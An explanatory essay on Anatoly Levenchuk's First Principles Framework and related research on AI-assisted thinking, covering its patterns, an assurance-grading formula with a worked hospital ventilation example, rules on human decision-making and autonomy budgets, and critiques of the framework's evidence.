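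The group without tools showed the most communication between brain regions and the ChatGPT group the least. In the StarTalk podcast episode *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, Kosmyna adds that 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote anything from the essay they had handed in a minute earlier. The other groups had much less trouble. The ChatGPT essays also resembled one another. Those on happiness relied heavily on words about careers, although all three groups came from the same student population.

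Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was lower than that of the group without tools. Those who had worked unaided now used ChatGPT, and their connectivity was higher. Kosmyna cautiously suggests that people may benefit from AI if they have first done the work themselves.

The swap is the most interesting part of the experiment and also the weakest. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, who study education at the University of South Australia, pointed out that the unaided group had practised writing without tools three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Practice alone could explain the difference. In a published comment on the paper, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings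 and inconsistent reporting. The failure to quote also has a simple explanation, because people can hardly remember sentences they didn't write. Kosmyna herself says that lower connectivity doesn't mean anyone became stupid. The experiment shows that people engage less with an essay when a chatbot writes much of it, but it doesn't show lasting harm.

Other research supports the same conclusion without brain recordings. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, an annotated talk, the Microsoft researcher Sarkar (2025) urges caution about Kosmyna's memory results but cites an experiment in secondary schools by Kreijkes and colleagues. Pupils who studied a text only with a language model remembered and understood less of it than pupils who took notes, with or without the model. This finding supports Levenchuk's rule about writing better than his school's stories about managers do.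 Sarkar also helped survey office workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, especially when they trusted the AI more and themselves less. Such self-reports can be badly wrong, as they were for METR's programmers.

Sarkar's remedy is to change the software. In his team's prototype, a worker reads a report and builds an outline by hand, while the program adds "provocations", short criticisms and counterarguments that she can reject. The program then drafts text from her outline. Levenchuk similarly divides systems thinking into guessing and criticising, and the prototype lets a machine help with the criticism without taking over the guessing. The evidence for the prototype is still thin, and in one of the team's studies, people's results were more varied with provocations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

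### How long the partnership might last

The builder of a personal system called Exobrain shares much of Levenchuk's outlook but doubts that it has a long-term future. The user dictates notes into a phone, and a language model files them and updates a single board of tasks, reminders and events four times a day. The system is meant to take over memory, attention and switching between tasks, and its builder wants it to count as part of the self rather than as an outside tool. So far it lays out options well but chooses among them poorly. The builder also considers it a delusion that merging with AI will stop AI from replacing people, and argues that in the long run the human part would contribute nothing and slow the rest down.

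In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust which program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Vaccaro and her colleagues found the same tendency across many tasks, with performance falling when people joined a stronger AI. Most work is less clearly defined than chess, and people also have to decide what the work is for, so their contribution may shrink more slowly elsewhere. But a hybrid superintelligence would need people to keep adding something as the machines improve, and in his half-sentence Levenchuk gives no reason to expect that.

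Levenchuk's theory would still apply if people were no longer part of the joint thinker, because an organisation made up only of AI programs would still be an agent by his definition, with an organism and an intellect. The change might be harder for his students, whose practical question is how many years their training will keep their judgement useful. The Exobrain's builder expects that period to end but is still adding features.

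## The First Principles Framework, 2025–2026

Levenchuk's First Principles Framework (FPF) is a long specification, written like a technical standard, for keeping meanings, claims, evidence and decisions consistent as work moves between people, tools and AI agents. He designed it to prevent ideas from changing meaning as they pass from one team member to another. For example, an AI agent's estimate of a hospital's airflow might go into a slide, a manager might read the slide as a test result, and a supplier might take the manager's email as an order. Levenchuk publishes the FPF on GitHub and credits AI programs with helping him write it.

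In FPF Reference's *Preface (non-normative)*, a copy of his introduction to the specification, Levenchuk writes that projects often fail because "the idea changes kind as it travels". His remedy is to keep separate written records of things people tend to confuse, such as a plan and the work done. He calls these records "thinking instruments". They extend his rule that thinking needs writing to teams with AI agents, whose fluent text can pile up faster than anyone can check it. The preface keeps the intellect stack as a teaching map of five broad areas.

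FPF consists of *patterns*, each of which describes a recurring situation, what tends to go wrong in it, a remedy and some checks. FPF Reference (2026), an independent website that republishes Levenchuk's text, had 284 pattern pages in June 2026. On the title page from that month, Levenchuk describes the full file as a working specification for AI agents and people using software tools, and directs human readers to a shorter introduction, the readme. People and AI agents can read the same text because it is English prose with numbered rules and labelled fields. In December 2025 Levenchuk called this style "human- and machine-readable pseudo-code".

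### From operating system to pattern language

In September 2025 Levenchuk presented FPF as "An Operating System for Thought" for engineers, researchers and managers. He named himself as primary author "with LLM assistance", meaning help from a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT. The specification was then a single file of 37,534 lines. The slogan and credit were the same in his readme of January 2026 and in one from March, which comes from a copy with 60 recorded changes.

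A copy with 62 changes has a different opening, in which Levenchuk offers an operating system for thought "for engineering, research, and mixed human/AI teams" and says it helps when the bottleneck is coordination rather than a shortage of ideas. By April he was crediting "AI-agents assistance". In the June version of *First Principles Framework (FPF) Readme*, Levenchuk (2026) no longer mentioned an operating system in the opening and called FPF a "standards-style pattern language". The July version keeps that wording, although the short description beside the files still begins with "Operating system".

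The new label is more modest. An operating system runs underneath everything a computer does, but Levenchuk now advises people to pick one FPF pattern and ignore the rest. The contents changed less. His September 2025 list of key ideas already included local meanings, the separation of plans from work, and a method of grading trust.

The new credit may reflect a change in how he works, since an agent can edit files and run checks, while a language model on its own only produces text. But it doesn't show which passages the AI programs wrote or how closely Levenchuk checked them.

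### Meanings, options and evidence

A *bounded context* is a marked-off area of work in which each word has one agreed meaning. Levenchuk wants a hospital's doctors, builders and accountants to keep their own vocabularies, and to write a *bridge* when a word or claim moves from one group to another. The bridge records what corresponds and what gets lost. Forgeplan, an outside explainer, illustrates the need with a meeting where everyone hears the same words but leaves with a different idea of what they decided.

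Contexts also determine what a missing entry means. Levenchuk's preface contrasts a party guest list with an aircraft manifest. If a name is missing from the guest list, the list may be incomplete, but an airline treats anyone missing from the manifest as not on the flight. A project cannot proceed without some lists like the manifest, so FPF users state where a list counts as complete and what would make them reopen it.

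Levenchuk asks teams making a choice to define "better" before they score any options. His example is a company deciding whether to buy, fine-tune or build AI agents for its product. He warns that without agreed criteria the "loudest option can win". He advises the team to list its criteria, such as cost, speed and safety, and to keep several options open until the comparison is clear. The team should also distinguish between the options it is still considering, a published shortlist and a final choice.

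An *evidence gap* is a missing result that the team needs before it can responsibly commit. Once it has the result, the team records its choice, which may be to pick an option, reject one, run a further test or send the question elsewhere. The plan, the permission to start and the work itself each need their own record. In the preface, Levenchuk reserves the name "decision-rationale records" for FPF's records of why he changed its own text, but some tools built on FPF use a very similar name for the record of any project decision.

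### Grading a claim

Levenchuk's *assurance calculus* is a method for grading how far people can rely on a claim. FPF Reference's *Trust & Assurance Calculus (F–G–R with Congruence)*, which reproduces his text, gives each claim three values. *Formality* (F) ranges from informal prose to machine-checkable proof. *Scope* (G) is the set of conditions under which the claim applies. *Reliability* (R) measures how well the evidence supports the claim, from 0 to 1.

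Most claims depend on several others. The formality of the whole is that of its least formal part, and its scope is the set of conditions that all the necessary parts cover. For reliability, Levenchuk takes the weakest necessary part and subtracts a penalty if the parts fit together badly:

R = max(0, min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) − Φ(c))

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the reliabilities of the parts, and c is the lowest *congruence level* among the links between them. The levels run from 0, a tentative guess that two things match, to 3, a verified equivalence. Φ is a table of penalties that users draw up themselves, with larger penalties for lower levels.

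A sample entry in FPF Reference's *Reliability R in the F–G–R triad* has three supporting claims, the weakest of which has a reliability of 0.82. Penalties for carrying evidence into another context reduce this to a final grade of 0.67. The entry has an expiry date because test results become outdated.

In an example from the same pattern, a laboratory finds that an adhesive keeps at least 85% of its strength for two hours at 120–150 °C. A factory wants to rely on the finding, but its measurements may be off by 2 °C. The bridge narrows the range to 122–148 °C, and the claim also loses some reliability because the two settings don't match exactly. Keeping the two effects separate is sensible, because someone who saw only a lower reliability score might still use the glue at 149 °C.

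Levenchuk also rules out raising a grade because of how something looks. A green dashboard tile, a compliance badge or a confident sentence from an AI program adds nothing unless someone links it to a specific claim and its evidence.

### An illustration with three designs

The people and numbers in this example are invented. Irina is designing the ventilation for a hospital wing with four operating theatres, and Pavel will maintain it. An AI agent runs simulations and looks up prices.

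They begin with a *problem card*, which requires every theatre to keep at least 80% of its normal airflow if one fan fails. They leave designs off the card so that nobody writes a favourite solution into the problem.

The next step is a *term sheet*. The agent has noticed that both engineers' documents describe fans as "available", but Irina means that a fan is ready to run, while Pavel means that he may switch it off for servicing. The sheet keeps both meanings and adds a bridge stating that a fan available to Pavel at a given hour is not available to Irina. Without the bridge, the agent might have counted on a fan that Pavel was about to take apart.

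They then agree on a *comparison frame* with three criteria, and only afterwards does the agent fill it in:

| Design | Airflow in the worst-affected theatre if one fan fails | Cost | Maintenance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large unit with a spare fan | 100% | €500,000 | 90 hours |
| Two linked units | 85% | €420,000 | 120 hours |
| A separate unit for each theatre | 0% | €380,000 | 160 hours |

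The separate units are cheapest but fail the requirement. The large unit needs less maintenance than the linked units but costs more. Neither is better on every criterion, so the team keeps both and records why.

Irina leans towards the linked units, but the 85% figure is only a prediction. The *evidence note* lists three pieces of evidence on which the claim of at least 80% airflow depends. The manufacturer's test of the same fan gets a reliability of 0.90, the agent's simulation gets 0.80, and airflow measurements from another hospital get 0.85. The other hospital's ducts are similar but not identical, so the team gives that link a congruence level of 2, which carries a penalty of 0.15 in the team's own table. Subtracting the penalty from the lowest reliability gives 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The team had agreed to rely on the claim only at 0.75 or above, so it has an evidence gap.

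The calculation helps in deciding what to do next. A better fan test would leave the result at 0.65, because the fan test is neither the weakest part nor the source of the penalty. Measuring the airflow in the new wing's own ducts would remove the penalty, and is therefore the choice entered in the first *choice record*. The new measurement supports the prediction and gets a reliability of 0.90, the penalty disappears, and the result rises to 0.80.

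The second choice record selects the linked units. It lists Irina and Pavel as the people who decided and cost as the reason, keeps the large unit as a fallback, and calls for reopening the question if the supplier changes the fan. It doesn't authorise anyone to start building.

Much of the benefit here comes before any arithmetic. The team found that a word was being used with two opposite meanings, set its requirement before seeing prices, and learned that its evidence came from somebody else's ducts. The numbers are less dependable, because people had to choose the three reliabilities, the penalty and the threshold.

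The rule is also less conservative than Levenchuk says if the reliabilities are probabilities. It is stricter than averaging, but the chance that every necessary part holds can't be higher than that of the weakest part and is usually lower, so the minimum is the most optimistic answer the probabilities allow. In the final version of the example, if the three parts are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.65, which is below the team's threshold and would change the decision.

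Levenchuk could reply that reliability isn't a probability. He defines it in the pattern on reliability as the strength of the support for a claim, though in the pattern on assurance he describes it as "how likely the claim or behavior holds". If reliability only measures support, a threshold of 0.75 has no obvious meaning, and the team would do better with grades such as weak, fair and strong, which he permits. He also lets users adopt a stricter rule if they can justify it, and they probably should for long chains of evidence.

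In the opposite case, when independent lines of evidence support the same claim, the rule is too strict. Levenchuk by default uses the reliability of the strongest line, so two separate tests with a reliability of 0.7 each still give 0.7, even though their agreement should increase confidence.

### Who may decide

Irina and Pavel made the choice in the example, but they could have left it to the agent. NeoLabHQ's *First Principles Framework (FPF) Plugin*, the guide to an add-on for AI coding assistants, rules this out. It states that "AI generates options; humans decide", calls this rule the "Transformer Mandate", and treats any architectural choice that an AI makes alone as a violation. The developers based the plugin on quint-code, a tool now called Haft, which also leaves the binding choice to a person and cites the same mandate.

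NeoLabHQ presents this as a core principle of FPF and derives it from the idea that a system cannot transform itself. Levenchuk has a similar rule that whoever or whatever makes a change must be distinct from the thing it changes. It appears in fpf-memory's *External Transformer & Reflexive Split (C-2)*, a copy of one of his patterns from January 2026. ("Transformer" here means the cause of a change, not the type of neural network.) When a robot calibrates itself, for example, the engineer should describe a controller that adjusts a set of sensors. People can then trace a fault to the part that caused it. The rule was still in the specification in June, according to FPF Reference's *A.12:4. Solution* (2026).

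This rule doesn't reserve decisions for humans. Levenchuk's own examples of agents include a script that updates a document. An AI agent that chooses a hospital's ventilation would comply, because it is changing the hospital's plans, not itself. However, the pattern doesn't allow the agent to be the only source of evidence that its work succeeded. In the illustration, somebody else would have to check the agent's simulation.

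Levenchuk deals with independent action more directly in FPF Reference's *RoC‑Autonomy Budget & Enforcement*. Anyone who describes a system as autonomous must publish an *autonomy budget*, a set of limits within which it may act alone. In one example, a warehouse robot may take 10,000 steps a day, at no more than 1.2 metres per second, and must stay at least half a metre from obstacles. In another, an automated role may release software up to three times a day. An autonomous system logs every action and stops when it reaches a limit. Someone in a different role must be able to pause it, and it may not restart itself.

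So the rule that humans decide appears to come from the toolmakers rather than from Levenchuk. It's reasonable for a coding assistant, where asking a programmer to confirm a choice of database takes little effort. But people who adopt FPF shouldn't assume that it guarantees human control. Levenchuk's pattern requires the supervisor to have a different role from the system being supervised, but doesn't require it to be human.

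FPF doesn't specify which decisions the agent may make, but it would still help with who signs off the oxygen pipes, because the team would have to write the answer down. The team might let the agent order filters up to €5,000 a month, with Pavel able to stop it, and leave every decision about oxygen to a named engineer.

### Use by others and objections

Most of the visible interest comes from programmers. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 1,235 GitHub stars for quint-code in March 2026, and skillsindex.dev's *quint-code* later showed about 1,400. Stars are bookmarks, so they show that people noticed the tool, not that they use it. Someone else built quint-code from Levenchuk's ideas, so its popularity is also weak evidence of how many people have read the specification.

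FPF's length is an obstacle. NeoLabHQ puts it at about 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and warns that loading it can quickly use up a customer's allowance. Levenchuk answers that nobody should read FPF from start to finish. His July readme has fifteen cards for common situations, such as comparing options or preparing a costly action, and each leads to a few patterns. Other developers also limit how much of FPF an assistant loads. Under skills.cat's *fpf problem solving skill*, a set of instructions for AI assistants, the assistant must open only the narrowest file that fits the question.

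FPF's technical vocabulary is hard to avoid. Levenchuk writes in the preface that readers shouldn't need it before FPF becomes useful to them, yet one of the cards in the readme offers a "FrameworkOrganizationDesignProposal@Context". He advises people to ask an AI assistant for help in plain language first, and to use the technical names only when they add precision. This may work well, but it makes readers depend on the assistant's understanding of the text, and those who can't follow the original will find it hard to tell when the assistant has misread it.

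Levenchuk expects some readers to find the ideas obvious. He replies by comparing an ordinary method to a cookbook and FPF to the layout of a professional kitchen. Flour and heat are nothing new, but a good layout lets many cooks work together. He concedes that FPF will feel heavy to an expert with a small, familiar problem. In the readme he advises against using it when feedback is quick and easy to get, the vocabulary is stable and nobody will need to check the decision later.

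Better AI might also make the framework unnecessary. Levenchuk thinks it won't, because a project must still settle what counts as evidence, who may rely on an answer and what work it has authorised. He is right about authorisation, which depends on people's agreement, not on the AI's ability. But a stronger model may distinguish guesses from test results without hundreds of pages of instructions.

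His own principles add to this doubt. In the preface he endorses the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods using more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. Levenchuk concludes that people should set goals, limits and checks and let AI agents search freely within them. That conclusion justifies the autonomy budget, but less clearly justifies 284 pages of patterns.

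Nobody appears to have published a measured test of whether FPF improves results. In one fairly inexpensive test, researchers could give the same AI model a set of realistic project decisions, once with FPF, once with a one-page checklist and once with neither, and ask experts to grade the answers without knowing which was which. The checklist would show whether a few simple habits, such as agreeing on criteria in advance, provide most of the benefit. A second test would need human teams, since FPF is supposed to help most when work passes between people over months.

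In place of such results, Levenchuk says that working projects and development programmes already use FPF, and that it is worth the effort when confusion would cause more trouble than the discipline does. Under his own assurance calculus, the first claim would raise confidence in the framework only if he specified what those projects gained and gave evidence that someone else could check. The second claim is true of any method and leaves open how often FPF meets that condition.
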